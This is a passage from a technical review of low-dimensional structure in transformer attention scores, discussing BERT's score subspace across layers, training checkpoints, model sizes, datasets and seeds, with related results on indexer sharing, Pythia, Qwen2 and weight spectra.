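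Bai and colleagues then removed half of the indexers and let the layers that lost theirs reuse an earlier layer's selection. To decide which indexers to keep, they measured how similar each layer's attention output remained when it used another layer's selection, and computed the arrangement with the highest total similarity. That arrangement was no better than keeping every second indexer. They also tried removing indexers one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal raised the model's prediction error least. The table gives averages over the same three long-input tests. The last figure is calculated from the separate scores.

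| Indexers kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 54.0 |
| Half, every second layer | 50.7 |
| Half, chosen by similarity | 49.8 |
| Half, chosen by prediction error | 54.0 |

Bai and colleagues explain that similarity only measures the effect on one layer. Two selections can agree almost completely and still differ in a few tokens that later layers need, and small errors accumulate from layer to layer. Kascade also chooses its layers by similarity and loses little accuracy, but it scores each passage by its worst token and gives more weight to layers in which attention changes the token vectors most. These precautions may explain part of the difference.

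The same caution applies to subspace overlap in BERT, because the energy that the shared directions miss could include a few attention scores that the output depends on.

Models can adapt to sharing if they are trained for it. When Bai and colleagues trained each remaining indexer to serve all the layers that used it, a model that kept every second indexer scored 51.6 on five long-input tests, compared with 51.0 for the full set. Released models now share indexers too. GLM-5.2 uses one for every four sparse attention layers, according to its developers' page, *GLM 5*. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a more flexible scheme in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where some layers reuse a selection unchanged and others choose again from a shared list of candidates. They say the drawback of reuse is that the selection is less specific to each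 layer, since shallow and deep layers may need to retrieve different tokens.

The loss from reusing a selection across layers grows with input length. In *LatentIndex*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the best attainable attention a selection captures in DeepSeek-V3.2. Reusing one selection across four layers lowered the figure from 99.3% to 98.9% at 4,000 tokens and from 90.0% to 85.1% at 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the layers that reused another layer's selection lost an average of 6.7 percentage points. They reduced this loss to 1.8 points by giving all four layers a common compressed representation of the tokens but letting each make its own selection. BERT's inputs of 128 tokens are far shorter, so high similarity in BERT is weak evidence about long inputs.

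Layers can also have similar attention without having similar keys. *BellowsKV* (2026) reports that a token's keys in adjacent layers of two models have a cosine similarity close to zero, although the vectors from which the layers compute them are similar. The reason is that each layer has its own key matrix. This is compatible with similar scores, because a score depends only on how a query and a key relate to each other. If one layer's queries and keys are those of another after the same rotation $R$, then

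$$(Rq_i)\cdot(Rk_j) = q_i \cdot k_j$$

and the two layers produce identical scores from keys that may look unrelated. A shared score subspace in BERT therefore does not imply that its layers learned similar query and key matrices.

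## How the leading subspace changes with training, model size and dataset

Besides comparing layers within one trained BERT, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared checkpoints from a single training run, models of different sizes, and different datasets. In each comparison, they used the spectrum to see how concentrated the energy is and subspace overlap to see whether the leading directions agree.

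The spectrum and the leading subspace can each change without the other. Suppose a head always produces a previous-token stripe of varying strength, and training replaces it with a next-token stripe. All the energy still lies in one direction, so the spectrum stays the same, but the old and new directions have zero overlap because the stripes share no entries. Suppose instead that energy spread evenly over 200 directions becomes concentrated in 20 of them. The spectrum becomes much steeper, but the original 200 directions still capture all the energy.

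### From random weights to the final model

Before training, the 100 leading directions of BERT-base hold about 35% of the energy. The next 100 can't hold more than that, so the top 200 hold at most about 70%. By the end of training, the top 200 hold almost 90%. Most of this concentration occurs in the first quarter of training, after which the spectrum narrows only slightly.

To see how the subspace's orientation changed during training, Bhojanapalli and colleagues projected the final model's score covariance onto the leading directions of earlier checkpoints. The overlap rose quickly. They describe the subspace as highly similar to the final one by a third of the way through training, or 150,000 of 450,000 steps with 1,024 inputs each, but don't give a percentage.

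| Point in training | Steps | Inputs | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | Top 100 directions hold about 35% |
| One quarter | 112,500 | 115 million | 14.7 billion | Spectrum has concentrated |
| One third | 150,000 | 154 million | 19.7 billion | Subspace closely matches the final one |
| End | 450,000 | 461 million | 59.0 billion | Top 200 directions hold almost 90% |

The gap between a quarter and a third may mean little, since both results come from checkpoints at intervals.

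The leading subspace is unlikely to have settled just because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had become small. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 10,000 steps and then fell linearly, so at step 150,000 it was still at about 68% of the peak. About 45% of the learning rate summed over all steps was still to come. The weights could therefore still change substantially after step 150,000, but the leading directions mostly stayed the same.

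Every checkpoint was trained from the same random starting weights, so the overlap does not show whether a run with different starting weights would reach the same subspace. The overlap also shows only that the early directions capture most of the final scores. The final directions might describe the early scores less well.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues call the initial spectrum "quite flat", which is true only by comparison with the final one. The top 100 directions initially hold 35% of the energy, but would hold only 0.6% if all directions were equally strong. Some of this difference needs no learning, because even random position vectors are the same in every text and so give each untrained head a fixed random pattern. If the vectors for token, stretch of text and position start out random and equally large, position supplies a third of each input vector's squared length, and the position-position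 term supplies 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, of the first layer's energy. If the boundary between the two stretches of text also never moved, their vectors would add to the fixed part and raise it to 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. Such patterns fill at most one direction per head, so they could account for much of the initial 35%.

### When diagonal patterns appear

The leading directions of the trained model are mostly diagonal, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues do not show the eigenvectors of earlier checkpoints. Evidence on when diagonals form comes from other models.

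Wennberg and Henter compared the first and second releases of ALBERT. The second, which trained for longer, had products of position vectors that were closer to a Toeplitz matrix and a higher average score on five language tests.

Besides training for longer, the second release added training data and removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, according to the developers' notes in *ALBERT*. Hugging Face's model card, *ALBERT Large v2*, lists the same kinds of change. The biggest version, xxlarge, offers the cleanest comparison because the developers say its two releases differ only in the number of training steps (1.5 million or 3 million). This is uncertain, though. In *Difference between v1 and v2 for xxlarge*, the GitHub user yanaiela pointed out that the developers' statement implies the first release also used extra data, while the ALBERT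 paper seems to describe training only on Wikipedia and books. The additional steps did not improve xxlarge's average score, so the smaller versions' gains may be due more to the other changes.

In preliminary experiments, Wennberg and Henter also trained models from scratch with only Toeplitz matrices to represent position. The heads quickly developed recognisable profiles, including attention to the previous or next token.

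*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) is the most systematic study of timing. It covers four sizes of Pythia, a family of decoder models with public checkpoints, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size, Trott examined nine models trained from different random seeds, at 16 checkpoints each, and measured how much attention every head gives to the preceding token in English stories. These attention weights correspond to a stripe just below the main diagonal of the score matrix.

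In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Across all seeds and sizes, a curve fitted to training step alone explained 95% of the variance in the highest previous-token attention in any head.

If BERT followed Pythia's schedule in tokens read, its diagonals would appear after about 2 billion tokens, or 15,000 steps, well before the end of the first quarter of training. But Pythia learns from a prediction at every token, whereas BERT predicts only 15% of them. Matching the number of predictions instead would take BERT about 102,000 steps, which is close to the 112,500 steps by which its spectrum has concentrated. Both estimates are converted from Pythia's schedule rather than measured in BERT.

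Individual heads can change suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies abilities that appear between two neighbouring checkpoints. In a repetition task, heads moved from roughly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns. Inserting the later attention patterns of the most influential heads into the earlier checkpoint made it perform the task as well as the later one. Many such sudden changes could add up to the smooth energy curve of a whole network.

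BERT's training curves pool all twelve layers and all attention patterns, so they could also hide differences between layers and between patterns. In Pythia-1.4B, *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared the weights of heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 with a theoretical prediction of what they learn first. Heads in layer 13 specialised soonest, and layer 2 was the slowest to approach the prediction. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows previous-token heads and attention to the first token separately in three models with about a billion parameters, because the two patterns need not develop at the same time.

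### Keys that become more alike

Some structure continues to develop late in training. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear formula can predict one head's keys from those of other heads, called reference heads. In the trained Llama-3.1 8B, the five best reference heads explained an average of 76% of the variance in a head's keys. Before training, a single reference head explained less than 5%.

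The low starting value is close to chance. If token vectors have 4,096 independent components and a head's random key matrix picks out 128 directions, another random head should explain 128/4,096, or 3%, of the first head's keys. Five heads should explain about 16%, far below the 76% in the trained model.

The study then follows OLMo-2 7B from its first checkpoints to about 4 trillion tokens. The key matrices within a layer share more directions as training proceeds, with the steepest rise late in training. Sharing among query matrices increases more slowly, while value matrices remain almost unrelated. At first, the best predictor of a head's keys is usually in another layer, but after 50,000 to 100,000 steps it is more often in the same layer. Much of the early pattern could arise because most of the candidate predictors are in earlier layers. With 32 layers of 32 heads, and predictors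 allowed from the same or earlier layers, about 94% of the candidates are in earlier layers.

These results are consistent with BERT's score subspace settling early, because a head's keys can change while its diagonal stays in place, just as two layers can produce the same scores from unrelated keys. A stable score subspace therefore doesn't show that the rest of the attention mechanism has stopped changing.

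### Small, base and large models

BERT-base and BERT-large have token vectors of different lengths, so their hidden layers are hard to compare directly. Their attention scores are easier to compare because a 128-token input gives a 128 × 128 score matrix in every model. One model's directions can therefore be applied to another's scores without conversion.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the spectrum broadens slightly as the model grows. In BERT-large, the top 125 directions hold more than 80% of the energy and the top 200 hold more than 85%. In BERT-base, the top 200 hold about 90%. The top 250 directions of BERT-base capture more than 70% of BERT-large's energy, whereas a random subspace of the same size would capture 1.5%.

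BERT-base's leading directions miss about 30% of BERT-large's energy. Part of this is energy that BERT-large's own top 200 directions also miss, since they leave out up to 15%. If the true values are close to the reported bounds, BERT-base's directions capture about 82% as much energy as BERT-large's own, and roughly half of the missing 30% comes from directions on which the two models disagree.

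BERT-large has 384 heads to BERT-base's 144, so it has room for more distinct patterns, but the extra heads need not add new directions. If all 384 heads produced fixed patterns of equal strength with nothing in common, the best 250 directions would capture only 65% of the energy. The actual spectrum is much more concentrated, so many of the heads must resemble one another or have little energy. The 30% of BERT-large's energy outside BERT-base's subspace could still come from a sizeable minority of heads. If every head had equal energy, 115 heads lying entirely outside the subspace would account for it. Small deviations in every head, such as slightly wider or narrower stripes, could equally explain it. Computing the overlap separately for each head of BERT-large would distinguish these cases.

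Size may not explain all of the mismatch. The two models also started from different random weights, and directions from a second BERT-base might miss some of the energy in the first one's scores too. Without that comparison, we can't separate the effect of size on the 70% from ordinary variation between training runs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also give no figure for the reverse test, which takes the directions from BERT-large and the scores from BERT-base.

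In Pythia, model size has more effect on the timing and strength of the previous-token pattern than on whether it appears. Trott found that larger models developed it earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads that may help resolve ambiguous words emerge along similar trajectories in the 14-million and 410-million-parameter models.

### Attention similarity in the Qwen2 models

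A newer comparison of model sizes found a much higher number, an average cosine similarity of 0.954 between attention matrices. In *IAM*, Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025) matched each head of Qwen2-72B, a decoder with 72 billion parameters, with the most similar head of Qwen2-7B on Wikipedia text. Cosine similarity here is the dot product of the two flattened matrices divided by the product of their norms. They cite a 2021 study that noted similar attention patterns in small and large versions of BERT.

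The 0.954 and BERT's 70% measure different things. Zhao and colleagues compared attention weights after softmax, one matched pair at a time, whereas subspace overlap compares raw scores for all heads together. Cosine similarity also depends heavily on the largest weights. Suppose two heads each give 80% of a token's attention to the first token and 20% to one other token, which is different for each head. Their cosine similarity for that row is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, although only their attention to the first token matches.

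The counts of matching heads suggest that a few common patterns account for many of the matches. With Qwen2-0.5B as the smaller model, one of its heads was the most frequent match for more than 1,200 of the 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B.

The similarity was much lower between model series, at 0.568 for Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B. These models split text into different tokens, so Zhao and colleagues first aligned the tokens by finding the longest sequence that both models shared. The drop therefore reflects differences in tokeniser, training data, architecture and size, and possibly alignment errors. They suggest that models within a series agree because they share an architecture and a training corpus, and because developers train some small models to imitate larger ones, but they did not test these explanations separately.

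Zhao and colleagues tested whether the matched attention works in practice. Replacing the attention weights in the second half of Qwen2-72B with their matches from Qwen2-7B raised the logarithm of perplexity from 2.136 to 2.414, which makes perplexity about a third higher. With matches from Qwen2-0.5B, the logarithm rose to 2.577. Replacing the most similar layers worked less well than replacing the last layers. They suspect that errors in early layers grow through the rest of the network.

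### Different English datasets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also collected attention scores on several datasets and found similarly concentrated spectra and a large overlap between the subspaces. They plot both results, but their text does not name the datasets or give values, so the finding is less precise than the one for model size. All the datasets were in English. They describe the comparison as one of different input distributions, which implies that the tokeniser, input format and model stayed the same.

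With a fixed model, some overlap between datasets is guaranteed. For example, a head that ignored its input would produce the same scores on every dataset. More generally, suppose mean patterns hold 80% of the energy and are the same on two datasets with equal total energy. Directions that capture 90% of the energy on the first dataset miss at most 10% of the total, so at least 70% of the total must be energy they capture from the mean patterns. They will capture at least that much on the second dataset too, even if the text-dependent parts have nothing in common. How much we can infer about English from the overlap therefore depends on the mean patterns' share of the energy, which is unknown. The next section discusses tests on code and random tokens, which change the input much more.

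Song and Zhong estimated almost the same rank for BERT's positional vectors on web pages as on Wikipedia, which suggests that the positional part changes little between the two datasets. Two sets of vectors can have similar ranks but point in different directions, but these sets come from the same model, which uses the same position embeddings for both datasets.

The dataset comparison varies the text given to trained models, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained all their models on the same Wikipedia and book text. Fine-tuning is an intermediate case, since it trains an existing model further on data for a task. In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues compared the similarity among BERT-base's heads before and after fine-tuning, using the GLUE benchmark datasets. The same before-and-after comparison would suit the score subspace.

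### Random seeds

Random seed is the easiest of the untested factors to vary, because suitable models already exist. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT-base that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. Computing a score covariance for each would show how much of the subspace is shared across runs. It would also provide the missing baseline for comparing BERT-base with BERT-large.

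In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention weights across small decoders trained from different seeds. They trained 26 designs, 50 times each for those with two to eight layers and five times each for those with twelve. They matched every head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run and averaged the cosine similarity over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least reproducible, especially in deeper models. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which are still much shorter than BERT's inputs.

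Bali and colleagues also found that training with AdamW instead of plain Adam made heads in the deeper models more reproducible, with almost no effect on prediction error. AdamW shrinks the weights a little at each step, independently of the gradient.

A layer's subspace can be stable even when its individual heads are not. Suppose a layer has two heads. In one run, the first head gives a score of 2 to the previous token and 1 to the next, and the second does the reverse. In another run, one head attends only to the previous token and the other only to the next. Each head's best match in the other run has a cosine similarity of 0.89, but both pairs span the same two-dimensional subspace. Trott's results also suggest that a pattern can be more reproducible than its location. Previous-token attention emerged at similar times in all nine seeds, but the layer where it was strongest varied more.

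In the decoders, Bali and colleagues found that the vectors passed between layers were consistently more similar across seeds than the attention heads were. Earlier work on BERT, such as *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), also compares these vectors across seeds rather than attention. That paper cites a result that equally good models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree on about 8% of MNLI examples.

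### Training objective, position scheme and language

All three BERT sizes learned from masked words and sentence pairs and used learned position vectors. Comparing BERT with decoder models would not isolate the effect of either the training task or the position vectors, because decoders also restrict attention to earlier tokens, and most rotate their queries and keys. ELECTRA is an encoder that learns to detect replaced words, and Wennberg and Henter found its position vectors closer to Toeplitz than BERT's. But ELECTRA also differs from BERT in other ways, and position vectors are only one source of the attention scores.

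Training encoders that differ in only one respect and comparing their score covariances would show how that difference affects the leading subspace. Ke and colleagues trained suitable variants of BERT-base when they separated the matrices for words and positions, but they compared the variants' accuracy and visible attention patterns, not their subspaces.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for other languages or for images. Word order is a reason to expect some differences between languages. In English, where "the" comes before its noun, a head that links determiners to nouns produces a stripe to the right of the main diagonal. In a language where the determiner follows the noun, the stripe would be to the left. A head that attends to the previous token could look the same in both languages. Trott cites work that found analogous circuits in models trained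 on different languages, but that work studied how heads work together and did not measure the leading directions of their scores.

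## Whether the structure comes from language, weights or position

Bhojanapalli and colleagues end their 2021 paper by calling the low-dimensional structure "fundamentally a product of the underlying language structure". They infer this from the overlap between layers and between models. In their introduction, they propose that because natural text is far more restricted than random sequences of words, the scores a model computes from it should be restricted too.

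Besides language, the layers and models share the same kind of position vectors, the same special tokens and the same training task, and any of these could produce common directions.

### What the architecture allows

Bhojanapalli and colleagues first considered whether the transformer's design forces the scores into a small subspace. They counted 2 × 128 × 768 = 196,608 degrees of freedom in the queries and keys of one BERT-base layer, far more than the 200 directions that hold about 90% of the energy.

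The count is an overestimate. A layer computes its queries and keys from the same 128 token vectors, so once training has fixed the weights, at most 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers can vary. Different queries and keys can also give identical scores. One head can produce only 128 × 128 score matrices of rank 64 or less, and the set of such matrices has 64 × (128 + 128 − 64) = 12,288 degrees of freedom. The argument still holds, because a set with 12,288 degrees of freedom can't fit into a 200-dimensional subspace.

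The head size of 64 does not force the score matrices into a small subspace either. Suppose token 5 has a non-zero query, token 9 has a key that matches it, and all other queries and keys are zero. The score matrix then has a single non-zero entry, in row 5 and column 9. If its input vectors were unrestricted, a head with ordinary fixed weights could produce such a matrix for any pair of positions, and these matrices together span all 16,384 dimensions.

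This shows what a head could do with arbitrary vectors, but real vectors can make some scores more likely than others. For example, BERT adds the same position vectors to every text, which favours scores that repeat across texts without making other scores impossible.

The flatter spectrum before training is stronger evidence. An untrained BERT has the same architecture as a trained one, so training must produce most of the concentration. But training on another kind of data might produce it too.

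### Training on Wikipedia or on random data

In their paper on reusing attention, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained one six-layer BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data, then measured the similarity between heads in different layers on 10,000 examples of each kind. The model trained on Wikipedia had more similar layers on both kinds of test data, and similarity depended more on the training data than on the test data.

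This supports an origin in the training data but counts against the mechanism in the 2021 introduction. If scores were restricted only because the input text is restricted, random input should have removed most of the similarity.

Random data is also an extreme comparison. If the tokens were independent, the context would contain no information about a masked word, and training would do little to develop useful patterns in the heads. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of language from that of other data with learnable structure. The layers of an image model in the same study were even more similar to one another than those of the BERT models, so this kind of redundancy doesn't require language. In this paper, the team attributes the redundancy to "the structure of the problem domain", a broader conclusion than in the earlier one.

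The lemma behind the team's result on random heads, mentioned earlier, assumes that all entries of the query and key matrices are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. If two such heads receive the same token vectors and have scores $a_{ij}$ and $a'_{ij}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_{ij} - a'_{ij})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij}^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a'^2_{ij}\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij}a'_{ij}\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_{ij}^2\big]$$

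The last term is zero because the heads are independent and their average scores are zero. Identical heads would have a difference of zero, so the architecture alone does not make two heads' scores match.

The experiment compared heads' attention weights, and the lemma does not imply that these are dissimilar for random heads. If two random heads both have scores close to zero, softmax spreads their attention almost evenly, so the similarity of their weights is close to 1.

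Nor does it rule out a shared subspace. For a random head of this kind, the average product of two scores is proportional to

$$(x_i \cdot x_k)(x_j \cdot x_l)$$

where the scores are $a_{ij}$ and $a_{kl}$, and $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$. The score covariance of many random heads thus depends on the dot products between token vectors. If these vectors consisted only of position vectors in a 12-dimensional space, every head's scores would lie in the same 12 × 12 = 144 directions, even though any two heads would be uncorrelated. The random-data experiment and the lemma both concern similarity between heads, so neither directly tests where the shared subspace comes from.

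### Position on code, random tokens and arithmetic

Song and Zhong estimated the rank and smoothness of the positional part of a model's token vectors, which is the average vector at each position, to test whether it keeps its structure on unfamiliar input. To measure smoothness, they split the table of dot products between normalised positional vectors into waves and calculated how much of the table the slowest waves account for. A table that changes gradually from one position to the next needs few fast waves, and they proved that this kind of smoothness also implies a good low-rank approximation.

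| Training data | Model | Test input | Estimated rank | Share in the ten lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and Wikipedia | BERT | Code | 12.46 | 70.2% |
| Web pages | GPT-2 | Code | 11.54 | 99.5% |
| Natural and programming languages | BLOOM | Random tokens | 10.44 | 95.6% |
| Shakespeare | Small decoder | Wikipedia | 5.43 | 84.0% |
| Addition problems | Small decoder | Addition problems | Not reported | About 50% |

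BERT's estimated rank on code is almost the same as on English text, where it was 12.54 and 12.62, but its positional part was weaker on code. The average relative norm of that part, calculated from the values Song and Zhong give for each layer, was 0.63 on code, compared with 0.76 on Wikipedia and 0.78 on web pages. The input text therefore affects how strong the positional part is, even when the estimated rank hardly changes.

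Some of this persistence is automatic, because BERT adds its position vectors whatever the tokens are. At the input, the estimated rank was 15 on all three datasets. The later layers are more informative because their vectors also depend on attention in earlier layers. The random-token result comes from BLOOM, which directly lowers scores between distant tokens in every layer. This could preserve positional structure on random input even if training contributed nothing.

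Song and Zhong also considered whether positional structure recurs across layers only because each layer adds its output to its input. In GPT-2, the vectors grew more than a hundredfold between the input and the final layer, and their cosine similarity to the input vectors was close to zero in every later layer. They concluded that simple copying doesn't explain the recurrence. However, adding one large vector to every token could produce both results while leaving the differences between positions unchanged.

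The addition model shows that the training data matters. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer decoder on strings such as "a+b=c", with numbers of 5 to 10 digits. It answered more than 99% of test problems of those lengths correctly, but its positional vectors and score matrices had abrupt breaks, as did those of a version with rotary position embedding. The small Shakespeare model was much smoother, and it is a fairer comparison than GPT-2 because it also reads single characters and is closer in size. The addition model's inputs had at most 33 characters, so the ten lowest frequencies made up a larger fraction of its frequencies than in the other models. This should have raised its score, but it still had the lowest.

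These results are consistent with models learning the structure from language and then storing it. In ordinary text, nearby words help predict one another, so training favors heads that attend to nearby positions. Once the position vectors and weights encode this pattern, it can also appear on code or random tokens, as did the diagonals that Cheng and colleagues found in decoders with rotary embedding.

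The structure could therefore come from language even though it persists on random tokens, but its persistence does not prove this. A model might learn the same diagonals from other sequences in which neighbours are informative. Addition is a poor test of this, because the digits that matter to one another are often far apart.

### Score spectra and weight spectra

Lee also asked whether single score matrices have low rank because of the text or because of the head's learned weights. To find out, Lee compared the score spectra described earlier with the spectra of the query-key matrix, the product of the query and key weights ($M$ in the expansion of attention scores). The table gives the number of components that hold 90% of the variance in the median head.

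| Model | Head size | Scores | Query-key matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 2 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 8 | 38 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 11 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 11 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 10 | 66 |

Lee concluded that the compression "lives in the data, not the weights". The spectra differ greatly, and the number of components needed for the scores varied by at most one between the five texts. But the weight spectra are not completely flat. If every component were equally strong, it would take 58 components to reach 90% at a head size of 64, and 116 at a head size of 128.

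Weights can contain a pattern even if their spectrum is perfectly flat. In the earlier example with wave-like position vectors, a query-key matrix produced attention to the previous token by rotating each pair of components. A rotation has equal singular values, so its spectrum is flat whatever the angle, but changing the angle moves the stripe. The singular values cannot show where the stripe falls, because that depends on how the matrix lines up with the position vectors.

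Song and Zhong found such an alignment in many heads of GPT-2 and BERT. They separated out the diagonal entries of each query-key matrix, rewrote the rest in terms of the leading positional directions, and removed the small values. In these heads, the remaining entries were concentrated in a block covering about 20 positional directions. The weights thus appear to store positional information, even if many other components are also strong.

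"Data" in Lee's comparison also includes much of what the model learned, because the scores depend on token vectors, which come from learned embeddings and, after the first layer, from earlier trained layers. The embeddings have their own structure. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) found about 10 to 30 unusually large singular values in GPT-2's table of token embeddings, well separated from the rest. Lee's texts were all in English, so the comparison does not show whether the same models would produce low-rank scores on random tokens.

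Cheng and colleagues found that in diagonal heads, the incoming token vectors and the weight matrices both had much higher rank than the queries and keys they produced. The low rank therefore came from the combination of vectors and weights. In the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the token vectors lie roughly on a cone, all making a similar angle with one axis, and the weights project them mainly onto that axis. As a result, all tokens receive similar queries or keys.

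In Qwen2.5-7B, the cause was instead the biases, which are learned constants that the heads add to the queries and keys. These were large enough to make different tokens' vectors similar. Lee's query-key matrix leaves biases out, so some of the low rank that Lee attributes to data in the related Qwen-2.5-3B could come from learned biases.

### Random-matrix studies of attention weights

Random matrix theory offers another way to look for structure in weights. In a large matrix of independent random entries, the squared singular values fall within a range given by the Marchenko-Pastur law. Values above this range in a weight matrix suggest structure that chance would not produce.

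Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, applied this test to 11 models, including BERT-base. They examined each layer's full query and key matrices rather than the product for each head. In BERT-base, about 275 of the 768 singular values in each matrix exceeded their threshold, and these accounted for about 87% of the sum of the squared singular values.

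Much of that count results from how the threshold is set. It depends on a noise level estimated from the median squared singular value, and for a square matrix the standard formula for the upper edge of the noise range gives a threshold of twice that median. In a purely random square matrix, about 31% of singular values would exceed this threshold, or about 240 of 768, and they would hold about 72% of the sum of squares. In BERT, 275 values exceed it and hold 87%, so the weights contain learned structure, but in far fewer than 275 directions.

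Removing all the outliers from Mistral-7B's query, key, value and output matrices reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 81.4% to 25.6%, close to chance. Dewage and colleagues removed an equal number of smaller singular values from LLaMA-2-7B, which lowered its HellaSwag accuracy by 5 percentage points and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by 12.9. The two experiments used different models and removed different amounts of energy. Removing most of a matrix's energy would probably do great harm whichever components held it. The loss on MMLU also shows, as Dewage and colleagues acknowledge, that the smaller components are not just noise.

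*SMoA* (2026) shows a similar bulk with outliers in the key weights of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. It also describes pretrained weight matrices as nearly full-rank, which agrees with Lee's finding that many components are needed. A weight matrix can have some unusually strong directions and still spread much of its energy over the others.

### Do the useful directions change with every text?

Lee claims that the best projection of a head's keys "changes with every context." This is compatible with BERT's fixed subspace, which consists of patterns over pairs of positions rather than components of keys.

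A small example shows that either can change without the other. Take two-token texts, keys with two components, and queries equal to the keys. In one text the keys are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and in another they are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, both texts give the score matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One score direction describes both texts perfectly, but no single key component does, because the first text uses only the first component and the second uses only the second. Conversely, if both keys in a third text are (1, 0), the useful key component is the same as in the first text, but all four scores are 1.

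The claim about keys also goes further than Lee's measurements. A flat weight spectrum means that we can't choose a good projection from the weights' singular values alone, but not that different texts need different projections. If the tokens in every text varied along the same ten directions, a fixed projection onto those ten would work even if the weight spectrum were perfectly flat.

In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) collected the keys of 11 decoder models on three English datasets and applied principal component analysis to each head. On average, about 80 of 128 components held 90% of the variance, and the number for a given layer was consistent across datasets. Ten components would be enough if every text used the same ten directions equally, but the pooled keys would need 116 if each text used its own ten, scattered evenly over all 128. The observed 80 suggests that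 the directions change somewhat between texts but that some are consistently preferred, although this is variance in the keys rather than in the attention scores.

They then used one fixed set of components for all inputs. Their method keeps the leading 25% to 50% of them, uses these to select the most relevant tokens, and computes exact scores for those tokens. At a setting that made attention up to 45% faster, accuracy fell by an average of 6.8% across eight models and six benchmarks. A fixed projection is therefore useful, at least for choosing tokens.

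In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fixed directions in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They split each head's query-key matrix into singular components and ranked these either by singular value alone or by singular value combined with how much real tokens vary along each component. The unmodified model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 70.81 on the question-answering dataset NewsQA. When they kept only the top-ranked components in layers 4 to 7, the score fell to 20.73 with the first ranking and 59.77 with the second, even though the first kept about ten more components per head. This supports Lee's view that the weights' singular values alone are a poor guide.

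But the better ranking still gives a fixed set of components. In the last four layers, Sanyal and colleagues kept an average of 29 of 64 components per head, and the F1 score on another dataset, SQuAD 2.0, fell from 83.01 to 82.85. Choosing the components from 100 examples worked about as well as choosing them from 19,548. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD also lost less than two points on NewsQA when they chose the components using only SQuAD. These results contradict Lee's stronger claim that fixed projections cannot exploit the low rank of scores, but they are consistent with the low component counts for single texts, since a projection that serves many texts may need more components than any one of them.

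### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train copies of BERT-base that differ only in their training data and random seed. One group would be trained on English and another on artificial sequences that have no grammar but in which nearby tokens predict one another. The leading directions of each model's score covariance could then be compared with those of an ordinary BERT given English text. Each group would need several seeds because even two models trained on English may have different leading directions.

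The table gives the subspace overlap expected if each explanation alone accounted for the structure. Untrained models and those trained on artificial sequences would also process English text, so that the input is the same for every model.

| Main source of the structure | Untrained | Trained on artificial sequences | Trained on English, reading random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architecture | High | High | High |
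| Any training data with informative neighbours | Low | High | High |
| Language in particular | Low | Low | High |
| The text being read | High | High | Low |

Existing evidence weighs against the first and last rows. The important comparison is between the middle two, which differ only for models trained on artificial sequences. Adding models trained on languages with different word orders would show whether the directions reflect language in general or English in particular. The comparison should also include the within-head covariance, because a head's mean pattern can hide changes in how it responds to the text.

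Researchers could separate the role of the query-key weights from that of the token vectors without training a new model. They would save the vectors that enter each layer of an ordinary BERT, then compute new scores from them with random query and key matrices. If the leading subspace largely survives, the token vectors are enough to produce it. If it disappears, the trained query and key weights are necessary. Repeating the calculation without the positional part of the vectors would show how much of the surviving subspace depends on position.

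## Whether the leading directions are enough for the model to work

The directions that hold most of the energy could still miss scores that BERT depends on. To test this, Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran the model on two kinds of approximate scores and measured how well it predicted. The first approximation projects each row of scores onto the leading eigenvectors, which saves no computation because it requires computing the whole row first. The second computes a few scores exactly and predicts the rest from them.

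### Predicting most scores from a few

Let $P$ be the set of scores to compute exactly, and let $a_P$ and $a_{\text{rest}}$ be the vectors of computed and remaining scores. The method estimates the remaining scores as $R\,a_P$, where the matrix $R$ is the same for every text. Write $C_{A,B}$ for the part of the covariance with rows in $A$ and columns in $B$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_{\text{rest},\text{rest}} - R\,C_{P,\text{rest}} - C_{\text{rest},P}R^\top + R\,C_{P,P}R^\top\big)$$

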